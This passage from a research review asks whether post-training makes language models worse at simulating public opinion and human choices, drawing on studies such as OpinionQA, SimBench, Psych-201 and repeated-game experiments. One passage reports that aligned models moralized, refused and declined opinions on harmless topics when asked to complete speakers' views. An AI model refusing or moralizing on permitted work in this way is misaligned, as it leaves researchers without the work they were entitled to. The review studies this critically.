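An older model family from the same developer shows a similar pattern. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) measures how unpredictable a response is to a separate base model given the other responses, weighted by how plausible the responses are. On one set of everyday instructions, the score for OLMo 2 7B fell from 0.481 in the base model to 0.329 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for about three-quarters of the loss. The drop at DPO is less certain, because the paper calls it significant but reports a p-value of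 1.0 on these prompts.

These studies measure the variety of whole texts, but a silicon sample often depends on the probabilities of a few answer options, which can behave differently. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, an earlier controlled study, found that supervised and reward-based tuning have different effects on the diversity of next-token predictions and of generated text. Token probabilities can also collapse. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt called for an even spread across options, more than 94 percent of calls produced the same option. For some prompts, the odds in favour of the leading option exceeded a million to one. Raising the temperature to 2 still leaves odds of about 1,100 to one. The study traces the collapse to post-training for instruction following.

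### Is collapse built into the objective?

GX-Chen and colleagues describe the loss of diversity as a natural consequence of the objective, one that would persist even with unlimited computing power, good data and perfect optimization. They note that a penalty weight of 0.001 is common. At that weight, if two answers are equally likely in the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimum makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly attributes the pressure to the goal of maximizing average reward. Moving probability to the best answer always raises the average, and a penalty counteracts this pressure but does not remove it. Without a penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the best answer.

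The mathematics is sound, but it does not cover supervised fine-tuning, which accounted for most of the lost diversity in both the Think models and OLMo 2. It also depends on rewards and starting probabilities, which come from data. Developers usually start preference training from the model that supervised fine-tuning has produced, so the starting distribution, p in the formula, is often already narrow. Suppose a model answers A 95 percent of the time after fine-tuning on one dataset and 70 percent of the time after fine-tuning on another. The same preference training, with a reward difference of 0.5 and β = 4, raises the first figure to 99 percent and the second to 95. The second version loses far more diversity at this stage, but both end with similar probabilities. The Think and Instruct lineages followed the same pattern.

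Karouzos and colleagues conclude that data determine when and how sharply diversity falls, but not its final level, and that raising that level probably requires a different algorithm. Two model lineages are weak evidence for a common final level, especially since one began from a model in the other.

Actual training can also depart from the theoretical optimum. According to the formula, a stronger KL penalty should keep a model closer to its more diverse starting point, but when Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty, the diversity of outputs for a given input fell further. A simple version of the theory also predicts that a model trained without the penalty will lose much of its diversity, yet the Olmo 3 developers used no penalty for the RL-Zero models, which kept 93 percent of theirs. That result can be consistent with the theory, because many of the rewards were for correct mathematics,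 working code or obeying explicit instructions, and such rewards don't favor one opinion over another.

The objective therefore explains why preference training narrows answers when rewards consistently favour one of them, but the data determine whether the rewards do so and how much variety there is to lose. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that some models are instead more varied than the human data they should match, depending on the model and the dataset. So a researcher cannot tell from the name of the training method how much variety a model has lost.

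Narrowing sometimes makes a model's answers more accurate. If 95 percent of people agree on something and the base model's answers are split almost evenly, a narrower distribution is more accurate. *SimBench* found that tuning improved simulations of questions on which people largely agree and worsened those on which they are divided. A model can also spread its answers widely and still match the public poorly, so narrowing alone cannot explain every error. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy that adjusts the rewards so that all sufficiently good answers become equally likely. This suits someone who wants several different solutions to a problem, but it would represent a public divided 60–40 as split 50–50.

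## Do aligned models simulate public opinion worse than base models?

Aligned models' narrower answers matter to a survey researcher only if they are further from the public's answers than base models' are. They usually are further when the model plays individual respondents. But when researchers instead ask what percentage of the public would choose each answer, large aligned models tend to do better than base models. Studies that seem to contradict each other have often tested different tasks.

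### Early models and American polls

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public. The models are now obsolete, so the results are of historical interest, but researchers still use the dataset, OpinionQA. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For each question, the team read the token probabilities of the lettered options, left out the option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to add up to 1.

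They compared distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the options into account. This distance is the smallest total movement, in steps along the scale, that turns one distribution into the other. Suppose everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-option scale. A model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away, and one that always answers "not at all" is three steps away. Dividing each distance by the largest possible distance, 3, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the models scores of 0.67 and 0.

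Moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people with low incomes were the base models' closest matches, but OpenAI's aligned models came closest to people who were liberal, well educated and well paid. This result is often taken to mean that tuning gave the models liberal opinions, but the scores for OpenAI's davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-003, an aligned one, are less simple:

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (aligned) |
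|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The aligned model matched every one of these groups worse than the base model did. Liberals scored highest on the aligned model because their score fell least. The two companies had not fully described their models, so other differences in training may account for part of the drop.

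One reason for the low scores is that text-davinci-003 typically gave a single option a probability above 0.99. Its answers implied, for example, that more than 99 percent of people approved of Joe Biden. Santurkar and colleagues exaggerated each group's most common answers and found that the model's answers were close to the exaggerated versions for liberals and moderates. The model gave the typical liberal answer but left out the many liberals who answer differently. AI21's aligned model, by contrast, behaved much like the base models, so tuning did not have the same effect at every company.

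Telling a model which group to represent made its answers only slightly more like that group's. The researchers tested this with 22 groups on 500 contentious questions, and for each question they used the result from whichever of three prompt styles worked best. Most models improved by similar amounts for every group, so the groups a model had represented badly were still represented worse than others.

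The base models' lead may be partly an artefact of the nearly even splits that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in base models' answers to lettered questions. When the public is divided, an even split is never very far from the real distribution of opinion, whereas putting all the probability on one option can be. The scores show that the aligned model was badly overconfident, but they are weaker evidence that the base model accurately represented Americans' opinions.

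### How aligned models handle dislike

Lyman and colleagues compared properly matched models, the base and aligned versions of six open models from Google, Meta and Mistral AI. In their first study, each prompt introduced a speaker, such as a Muslim or a Democrat, and stated that the speaker liked, disliked or felt neutral about some group. It then broke off just before the speaker's opinion. Each of the 12 models completed 450 such prompts, for a total of 5,400 completions. GPT-4o classified the completions and agreed with three human coders almost as well as they agreed with one another.

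Given the same unfinished text, aligned models produced moralizing in about 40 percent of completions, compared with about 1 percent for base models. One aligned model, asked to continue as someone who liked Asian people, praised the sentiment and then warned against generalizing. Many completions were also written in the voice of an AI assistant. An instruction to finish the sentence "without editorializing or responding as an AI assistant" reduced this, but almost a quarter of completions still had the problem. Refusals became more common with added instructions, reaching up to ten times the base models' rate of 2 percent.

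The researchers kept that instruction for the aligned models when they compared the opinions themselves. About a third of the base models' completions said something negative about the group, compared with 9 percent of the aligned models'. Since a third of the prompts described a speaker who disliked the group, a faithful simulation would be negative about a third of the time. The aligned models therefore produced nearly three-quarters fewer negative completions than a faithful simulation would. Nearly 80 percent of the base models' completions were consistent with the attitude in the prompt, almost 20 percentage points more than the aligned models'. Most of that gap came from the prompts about dislike. When the speaker was neutral, the aligned models were slightly more consistent than the base models.

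It would be hard to guess from a topic's sensitivity how much tuning affects a model's answers. On political parties, base and aligned models gave opinions about equally often and matched the prompt about equally often. Yet some of the largest gaps concerned people whose favourite colour was orange, green or purple, because aligned models often declined to give an opinion about them. When the models gave the same speakers' views on cargo shorts, the aligned ones did slightly better. Researchers therefore need to test a model on a study's actual questions, even those that seem harmless.

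### Four words for each party

The prompts in that first study supplied the attitude, so the models did not have to predict what anyone thinks. In their second study, Lyman and colleagues had models list four words that describe Democrats and four that describe Republicans, a task on which GPT-3 had previously done well. They described 1,322 real survey respondents to each model by ideology, party, socio-economic status, age and gender, and compared the models' words with the respondents' own.

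Refusals fell to under 0.1 percent for both kinds of model. This time the base models were harder to work with. Five of the six wrote four words and then kept going, in one case repeating a sentence about the speaker's background until the output ran out of space. Most of the aligned models stopped after four words. The smallest Gemma base model usually produced a single word, and its aligned version did so more than half the time, so the researchers dropped both.

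Tuning brought some results closer to the human data. Aligned models mentioned social groups about as often as people did, while base models mentioned them too often. In four of the five remaining pairs, the aligned model's words revealed the writer's party about as clearly as real respondents' words did, or at least came closer to that level than the base model's. Tuning overcorrected the tone, from more negative than the respondents' to more positive. It also moved the share of extreme descriptions further from the human figure.

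The respondents used negative and extreme words more often for Republicans than for Democrats. The base models reproduced this difference, but it was much smaller in the aligned models. A political scientist who relied on the aligned models would conclude that Americans judge the two parties much more similarly than these respondents did.

### Different people or the same person twice?

One person can answer the same question differently on two occasions, so a wide spread of answers does not prove that a simulated population contains different kinds of people. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) measured variation between people separately from variation within one person. In an earlier experiment, people had twice chosen the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". The researchers had models simulate 150 people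 doing the same task.

Each word's score is the average distance between different people's colours minus the average distance between one person's two colours, ignoring the sign, divided by √2. If one person's two choices for "obligation" are 10 units apart on average and different people's are 32 apart, the score is 22 ÷ √2, or about 15.6. A population of near-identical people would score close to zero, however erratic each of them was. The real participants averaged 15.82, and no model reached that figure.

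A second task asked questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A statistical model then grouped the answers and estimated the probability that a population held more than one concept of each word. For real people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. Most models scored lower, and their simulated people generally disagreed no more about politicians than about animals. Adding unrelated or scrambled sentences to the prompt increased variety more than describing a person did, which suggests that much of the extra variety was noise.

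Alignment lowered the colour score by about 0.5, which is small beside the human score of 15.82, and the probability of several concepts by about 0.08. Neither figure comes from comparing an aligned model with a base model. In four of the five pairs, the "non-aligned" model had already been trained to follow instructions. The fifth pair included the base version of Llama 2, but Murthy and colleagues left that model out of both analyses because it gave so many invalid answers. Their results therefore show mainly what preference training does to a model after instruction tuning. Supervised fine-tuning often removes much of a model's variety, so the total loss from the base model could be larger. All the models had 7 billion parameters, so the study cannot show whether larger ones behave differently.

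### SimBench and its score

*SimBench*, the broadest comparison so far, combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, personality tests, moral dilemmas and economic choices, with participants from more than 130 countries. The researchers tested 45 base and aligned models. In 7,167 test cases, a model has to predict how responses are distributed across a whole population, and in another 6,343, how they are distributed within a particular group, such as people aged 30 to 49.

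The score uses the total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It equals the share of answers that would have to move to another option to make the two match. The basic formula is:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) ÷ TVD(P, U))

P is the human distribution, Q is the model's, and U is an even split across the options. A perfect prediction scores 100, one as accurate as an even split scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0.

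Two invented questions with three options each show how it works:

| | Divided question | Score | Question with wide agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50/30/20 | | 90/8/2 | |
| Base model | 40/35/25 | 40 | 60/25/15 | 47 |
| Aligned model | 90/10/0 | −140 | 98/2/0 | 86 |

On the divided question, the base model is off by 10, 5 and 5 percentage points, so it misplaces half the sum, or 10 points. An even split would misplace 16.7, which gives the base model a score of 100 × (1 − 10 ÷ 16.7), or 40. The aligned model correctly identifies the most common answer but misplaces 40 points, more than twice as many as an even split. On the other question, the aligned model's overconfidence does little harm. It misplaces only 8 points, compared with 30 for the base model and 56.7 for an even split.

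The basic formula fails when people's answers split exactly evenly, because the denominator is then zero. *SimBench* therefore divides each error by the average error, over the whole dataset, of predicting an even split. If the two invented questions made up a dataset, that average would be 36.7 points. The aligned model's score of −140 would become −9, and its average over both questions would rise from −27 to 35. The base model's average would rise only from 44 to 45. The published scores penalize overconfidence on divided questions much less than the basic formula would.

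### Thirteen pairs

The full results in *SimBench* include 13 base models whose aligned versions were also tested:

| Model | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.2 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.3 | 23.8 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.9 | 18.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.5 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.9 | 20.8 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.7 | 18.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 | −0.2 |
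| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.6 | −21.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.7 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.8 | −12.0 |

The aligned version won in seven pairs and the base version in six, and the outcome depended largely on model size. All six aligned models with at least 14 billion parameters beat their base versions, and all five with 8 billion or fewer lost. The aligned Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 40.8, while the best base model scored 15.9. Claude has no public base version, so its lead could come from its size or training text as much as from its tuning.

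The stages of tuning also had different effects. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the score of OLMo 2 32B from 15.9 to 11.3, but preference training then raised it to 19.8. In the 7B version, every stage lowered the score. A small model may be less able to work out a plausible set of percentages, which aligned models had to do in this test.

In 11 of the 13 pairs, tuning also reduced error more, or increased it less, in the test cases about particular groups than in those about whole populations. This is only suggestive because the two sets contain different questions, but a model trained to follow instructions might well make better use of a description of a group. Still, the five best models all did worse at predicting a group's answers than at predicting the general population's answers to the same questions. The drop averaged 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they were and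 1.2 points for men and women.

### Agreement and disagreement

*SimBench* sorted questions by the entropy of the human answers, scaled from 0 when everyone agrees to 1 when answers split evenly. Where people agreed, tuning raised the score by as much as 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew and became a loss at an entropy of about 0.8. The two invented questions, with entropies of 0.94 and 0.34, fall on either side of this point.

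On a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24, so many of the questions that divide voters are in the range where tuning does harm. Researchers can't apply the threshold mechanically, though, because the correlation of −0.94 between entropy and the gain from tuning is based on averages over many questions. In a regression on individual predictions, entropy, the dataset and the model together accounted for only 17 percent of the variation in error.

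The base models' advantage on divided questions could also come from predicting a nearly even split whatever the question. Their errors were small where people were divided and large where they agreed, as a constant even split would produce, and most of their overall scores were not far above zero. *SimBench* also read their answers from lettered options, the format in which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found little information. The crossover is therefore good evidence that aligned models are too confident about divided publics, but it does not show that base models can predict how those publics divide.

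The researchers then tried to separate the harm done by narrowing from the other effects of tuning. On average, tuning lowered the entropy of a model's answers by 0.11 on the same scale. Other things being equal, a model's score rose by 15.6 points for each unit of entropy, so the narrowing lowered scores by about 1.74 points. With entropy held constant, aligned models scored 6.46 points higher than base models. Tuning therefore raised scores by a net 4.72 points. *SimBench* attributes the gain to better instruction following. It attributes the narrowing to the reverse KL in preference training, but GX-Chen and colleagues dispute that explanation.

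But the researchers also measured the two kinds of model differently. They read token probabilities from the base models, whereas they asked the aligned models to estimate what percentage of a group would choose each option. The 6.46 points therefore combine the effects of tuning and of asking for a stated distribution. When the researchers read the token probabilities of aligned models instead, every one they tried scored much lower, and many scored far below zero.

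The main results cannot show whether an aligned model would produce a better silicon sample than a base model, because the aligned models in those results never simulated individual respondents. Using the best method for each kind of model is still reasonable for someone who only wants accurate percentages.

### The same models on both tasks

In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) gave both tasks to three pairs of base and aligned models from the Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 families, using 59 questions about the economy from a Pew survey. The models answered for Americans in general and for six groups, including Republicans, Protestants and people with high incomes.

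For the silicon samples, the models answered in their own words, as if in an interview, without seeing the options. Another language model assigned each answer to an option. This avoids the bias toward particular letters, although the second model's classifications agreed only moderately with an expert's (kappa 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement). Base models continued an interview transcript, while aligned models were told to play a participant. For the stated distributions, both kinds of model saw the options and estimated the percentages. The table gives the average TVD from the human answers, so lower is better. An even split would score 0.271.

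| Model | Silicon sample: base | Silicon sample: aligned | Stated distribution: base | Stated distribution: aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The aligned models' silicon samples were much worse than the base models' in all three pairs, and much worse than an even split across the answer options. The researchers had raised the temperature to 1.5 to make the aligned models' answers more varied, but this did not prevent the loss of variety. When the models stated the distribution of answers directly, the two larger aligned models did better than their base versions and the smallest did slightly worse, much as in *SimBench*.

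By this measure, the base models' silicon samples were hardly better than an even split either. They did better on the Wasserstein distance, which treats near misses as smaller errors, and beat the even split in 20 of 21 comparisons. The best evidence that they contained real information comes from the differences between groups. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured how far apart each pair of groups was in the human data and in each silicon sample. The rank correlation between the human and silicon distances was 0.61 to 0.75 for base models and 0.35 to 0.59 for aligned ones. An even split could not produce such a correlation, because it is the same for every group.

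The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70 percent of their real size, while the aligned models roughly doubled them. Narrowing the range of answers can exaggerate differences if it pushes each group toward its own most common answer, though it makes groups more alike if it pushes them all toward the same one. If 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another agree with a statement, the gap is 20 points. A model that always gives each group's most common answer would widen that gap to 100 points, and a sociologist using it would find a society far more polarized than the real one.

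*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* shows the same contrast within one aligned model, GPT-4o. The model answered 100 questions from OpinionQA while playing 100 people described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. Its answers had an average TVD of 0.46 from the Pew results, compared with 0.22 when the researchers asked it for the percentages directly. In a smaller test, they put the same question to the same simulated person 50 times, and in 57 percent of cases all 50 answers were identical. Thousands of real people share the same six characteristics but disagree with one another, and a model that always gives the same answer for them leaves that disagreement out.

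### Newer models

The highest-scoring models in *SimBench* date from the first half of 2025 and are now several generations old. Newer models may do better, since scores rose with size within most model families and, among eight models, correlated at 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Extra reasoning before answering made no meaningful difference.

Grief-Albert and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, on stated distributions. Its average TVD of 0.142 was clearly the lowest in their study and a little over half the TVD of an even split. The model still put about one answer in seven under the wrong option, on questions from a 2019 survey.

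Progress is less clear on narrower subjects. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) ran 30 tests on 12 models and found that newer models were only modestly better and that smaller models often beat larger ones from the same family. GPT-4.1, which came third in *SimBench*, came last here with 50.4 points, while the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite came first with 63.6. One explanation is that very capable models reason too carefully to imitate people who follow rules of thumb about passwords and privacy.

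Nor do these results show how much tuning costs the most advanced models, because their developers do not release the base versions.

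## Does the same loss appear when models predict behaviour?

Base models usually predict people's choices in experiments better than aligned models do. Psychologists and economists have collected millions of these choices, which allow a much larger comparison than opinion polls do. The base models' lead is small in psychological experiments and large in repeated games, but aligned models tend to do better on some simple decisions that people make only once. Answering a survey question is also a one-off decision, so these results may not carry over to public opinion.

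### A probability for every choice

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a dataset of 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments. Each participant's session is a single text containing the instructions, everything the person saw and every response, in order. In one experiment, people pressed E if a word existed and R if it did not. One participant correctly pressed R for "bunkpunk" but wrongly pressed R for "seaplane". To predict this person's responses well, a model has to allow for mistakes as well as know English.

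The model reads the transcript up to a response and assigns a probability to the response the person actually gave. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, as in base training, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. The most accurate model, Qwen2.5-72B, had an average penalty of 1.557, equivalent to giving every response a probability of about 0.21. This probability is low partly because some experiments ask for free word associations, which have a huge number of possible answers.

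Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. For each experiment:

d = (tuned model's average penalty − base model's average penalty) ÷ standard deviation of the penalties

They then averaged d over the experiments. A positive value means the tuned model predicted people less accurately than the base model. Suppose the base model typically gives the person's response a probability of 0.50 and the tuned model gives it 0.45. Their penalties are 0.69 and 0.80, so d is about 0.11 if the standard deviation is 1.

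The average d was 0.11 for models tuned to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to process images. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, and all three are below that. If the penalties were normally distributed, a d of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen penalty from the base model was lower than one from the tuned model about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the models were equally good.

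The loss is more consistent than these figures suggest. Some responses are far easier to predict than others, which increases the standard deviation and shrinks d, even if tuning makes nearly every prediction slightly worse. The base model predicted better than its tuned counterpart in almost every direct comparison, across model families, sizes and kinds of training. For scale, Centaur, a model trained on human choices, gained 0.28 on unfamiliar tasks.

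The gap has also widened with each generation of instruction-tuned Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same generations, so the gap may have widened because the tuned models improved less, not because they became worse at predicting people.

Tuning did the most damage in experiments on reasoning and on how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models suit language experiments because they are models of human language, and that training for correct answers overwrites the shortcuts and biases in human reasoning. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them. Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen had earlier found the opposite for language in *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like*, which tested three versions of the now-obsolete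 GPT-3 on tasks such as judging whether a sentence is acceptable. The gap was close to zero as recently as Qwen2, so the effect of tuning may have changed as developers changed their methods.

### Too certain, or wrong?

Tuned models might score worse in this comparison only because they are too certain. Suppose people choose A 70 percent of the time. A base model that gives A a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.61. A tuned model that gives A a probability of 0.99 has an average penalty of 1.39, because its penalty is 4.61 each time someone chooses B. But if only each model's most likely answer is scored, both models predict A and are right 70 percent of the time.

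Excess certainty alone would therefore leave accuracy unchanged. But when Binz and colleagues measured accuracy in experiments with a fixed set of choices, the tuned models' most likely answers matched people's responses less often than the base models' did. Tuning must therefore have changed the most likely answer in some cases. Preference training can do this when a less common answer earns a high enough reward. Excess certainty may still cause part of the loss, but the test does not show how much.

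The format of the transcripts does not explain the result either. Binz and colleagues gave all the models plain text in the main comparison, which might have favoured base models, but the instruction-tuned models did even worse with their usual chat formatting.

### Repeated games

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 pairs of base and aligned models predicted 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that can lose value each round. In the persuasion game, a buyer decides 20 times whether to trust a seller's description of a product. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price. The study also used ten-round versions of two matrix games, which are defined by a table of payoffs. In the Prisoner's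 Dilemma, each player cooperates or defects. In the Battle of the Sexes, players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. People played all these games against language models, but did not know for certain that their opponents were models.

At each decision, the researchers read the token probabilities of the possible choices, such as "accept" and "reject". They then correlated these probabilities with what people did. Whichever model in a pair had the higher correlation won the comparison. The study also included two kinds of one-off decision:

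| Task | Base model wins | Aligned model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the repeated games, base models predicted behaviour better in 213 comparisons and aligned models in 22, a ratio of 9.7 to 1. These counts exclude comparisons in which either model gave the permitted choices less than 80 percent of the probability, or in which both correlations were below 0.3. Without these filters, the count is 380 to 100, or 3.8 to 1. The 120 model pairs are also not fully independent, since 32 come from the Qwen family.

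Prompt format had little effect on which type of model won. Base models led by 5.0 to 1 when both models in a pair received the same plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the aligned model's chat format, which the base models had never been trained on. Across ten wordings of the bargaining and negotiation prompts, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. In one wording, the model had to predict what a participant had decided instead of playing the game itself, and base models won that version by 105 to 3.

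A correlation ignores constant errors. If an aligned model overestimated the chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points for every offer, its correlation would not change. The aligned models' low scores therefore mean that they misjudged which offers people would accept, not just how many. In bargaining, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a correlation of 0.39 and the aligned version −0.27, so the aligned version tended to give a higher probability of acceptance to offers that people refused than to offers they accepted. The typical gap between base and aligned versions in bargaining also grew with model size, from 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. But no base model reached a correlation of 0.5 in bargaining, persuasion or negotiation.

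### One-off decisions

Aligned models predicted behaviour better in the first round of these games, before the players had any shared history. They led by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion, although only the bargaining result is statistically significant. From the second round on, base models led by 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion.

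In the lottery task, people chose between two gambles, such as a 60 percent chance of $10 (otherwise $2) and an 80 percent chance of $7 (otherwise $1). Aligned models predicted the share of people choosing each gamble better than their base models did in 62 of 90 pairs, but this depended on the model family. In the unfiltered results, the base model had the higher correlation in 21 of the 32 Qwen pairs and the lower one in eight. Tuning raised the correlation of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.19 to 0.67, but slightly lowered that of Qwen2.5 72B, from 0.77 to 0.74. Perhaps tuning helped mainly where the base model had trouble with the task itself.

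The evidence from one-shot matrix games is harder to judge because the reported results conflict. Aligned models won by 4.1 to 1 overall and led in all 12 types of game, across 2,416 games and about 93,000 decisions. But the detailed results list correlations between −0.13 and 0.16 for every model, so low that the researchers should have excluded every pair. If those figures are correct, neither kind of model could predict these games, and the win count means little. The detailed results may be wrong, but until somebody resolves the discrepancy, the lotteries and the first rounds of bargaining are better evidence that aligned models have an advantage.

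### Approved, rational or following a pattern?

Shapira and colleagues argue that tuning moves models from descriptive prediction (how people act) toward normative prediction (how people should act). Annotators reward cooperative, fair and polite responses, but people in repeated games bluff, retaliate and hold grudges. If so, an aligned model should predict people well only when they behave roughly as the norms recommend. The reversal on one-off decisions fits this account. It also counts against the idea that tuning simply makes models less capable, because that would have hurt them on every task.

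But "normative" can mean either socially approved or rational, and these can conflict. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing their choice alone. Annotators who like cooperation would be unlikely to approve of that outcome. The study's direct evidence for a normative shift is that aligned models' predictions for one-shot games were closer to Nash equilibrium, with an average correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.28 for base models. This suggests a shift toward rational behaviour more than toward socially approved behaviour.

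Other research does not settle which kind of shift matters more. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) proposes that language models calculate only the rational choice and miss people's systematic departures from it. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to cooperate more than people do, and *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) cites earlier studies with similar results. A model should overestimate how often people cooperate if it predicts approved conduct, and underestimate it if it predicts rational conduct. Shapira and colleagues' correlations cannot distinguish the two, because they do not depend on the average level of the predictions.

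*Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of a shift toward socially approved answers in surveys. The researchers had models answer questions from three large surveys and a study of risky choices, then measured whether the answers were kinder, safer or more socially acceptable than people's, with zero meaning no difference. Every model leaned toward answers that make the respondent look good, but the average lean was only 0.059 on those questions and 0.027 overall. Instruction tuning increased this lean in four of five sizes of Qwen2.5. The lean was smaller when models predicted a person's answer than when they played that person. When the researchers described antisocial people to three models, the models' answers still did not fall below the human average on looking good, helping others or avoiding harm.

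*Whose Norms?* (2026) likewise found that models were better at judging a culture's norms than at predicting personal choices. So the approved-conduct account has some support, but the lean that Li and colleagues measured seems too small to explain on its own why aligned models do so badly in repeated games.

The results also fit an explanation that does not involve norms. In a repeated game, earlier rounds contain strong clues about what a player will do next. Base models are trained to continue the patterns in a document, and tuning may make a model rely less on those patterns. Aligned models would then predict less accurately than base models from the second round on, even if annotators had no views on bargaining. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the base models' advantage comes from how they use the history of a game.

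### From experiments to attitudes

Most experiments in Psych-201 study learning, risk, language and similar topics, and only a few study moral judgement. Its transcripts also give a model far more information than a survey question does. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained base models on transcripts from the earlier Psych-101 dataset, then hid what participants saw and the feedback they received. This removed 75.7 percent of the models' gains from training, even though participants' earlier choices remained visible. A survey answer about immigration comes with no such record of trials and feedback.

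Binz and colleagues also placed a short interview before each transcript, with details such as the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and diagnoses. This hardly changed how well models predicted individual responses, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. It didn't help in studies of development either, where age is known to matter. The transcripts already showed how each participant behaved, which probably left little for a description to add, so this result doesn't show that describing respondents to a model is pointless.

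Personal details can also help a model reproduce differences between groups while barely improving its predictions about individuals. Suppose 55 percent of older people and 45 percent of younger people agree with a statement. A model given each respondent's age can reproduce this 10-point gap, which a pollster would care about. But its average penalty, which is based on the likelihood it assigns to each person's answer, would fall only from 0.693 to 0.688.

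Even if aligned models predict one-off decisions well, they may not suit surveys. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that aligned models produced much worse silicon samples than base models did. The choice of measure may partly explain the difference. Suppose the shares of people who choose the first gamble in three lotteries are 40, 50 and 60 percent, and a model predicts 10, 50 and 90 percent. The correlation is a perfect 1, but two of the predictions are wrong by 30 points, so a better correlation is not enough for a researcher who needs the percentages. An aligned model can therefore rank decisions correctly and still exaggerate how much people agree. *SimBench* also found that tuning does this kind of harm.

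### The largest closed models

All the base models in these comparisons are open, and the largest have about 70 billion parameters. The loss grew with model size in the repeated games and with each new generation of Qwen on Psych-201, so neither study gives reason to expect it to disappear in bigger models. But extending those trends to the leading closed models would be a guess, because their training differs and outsiders cannot test their base versions.

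Tests of closed models show signs of a similar loss. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with people who chose their own goals in a learning game. Every model differed more from the person it most resembled than people differed from their own closest match.

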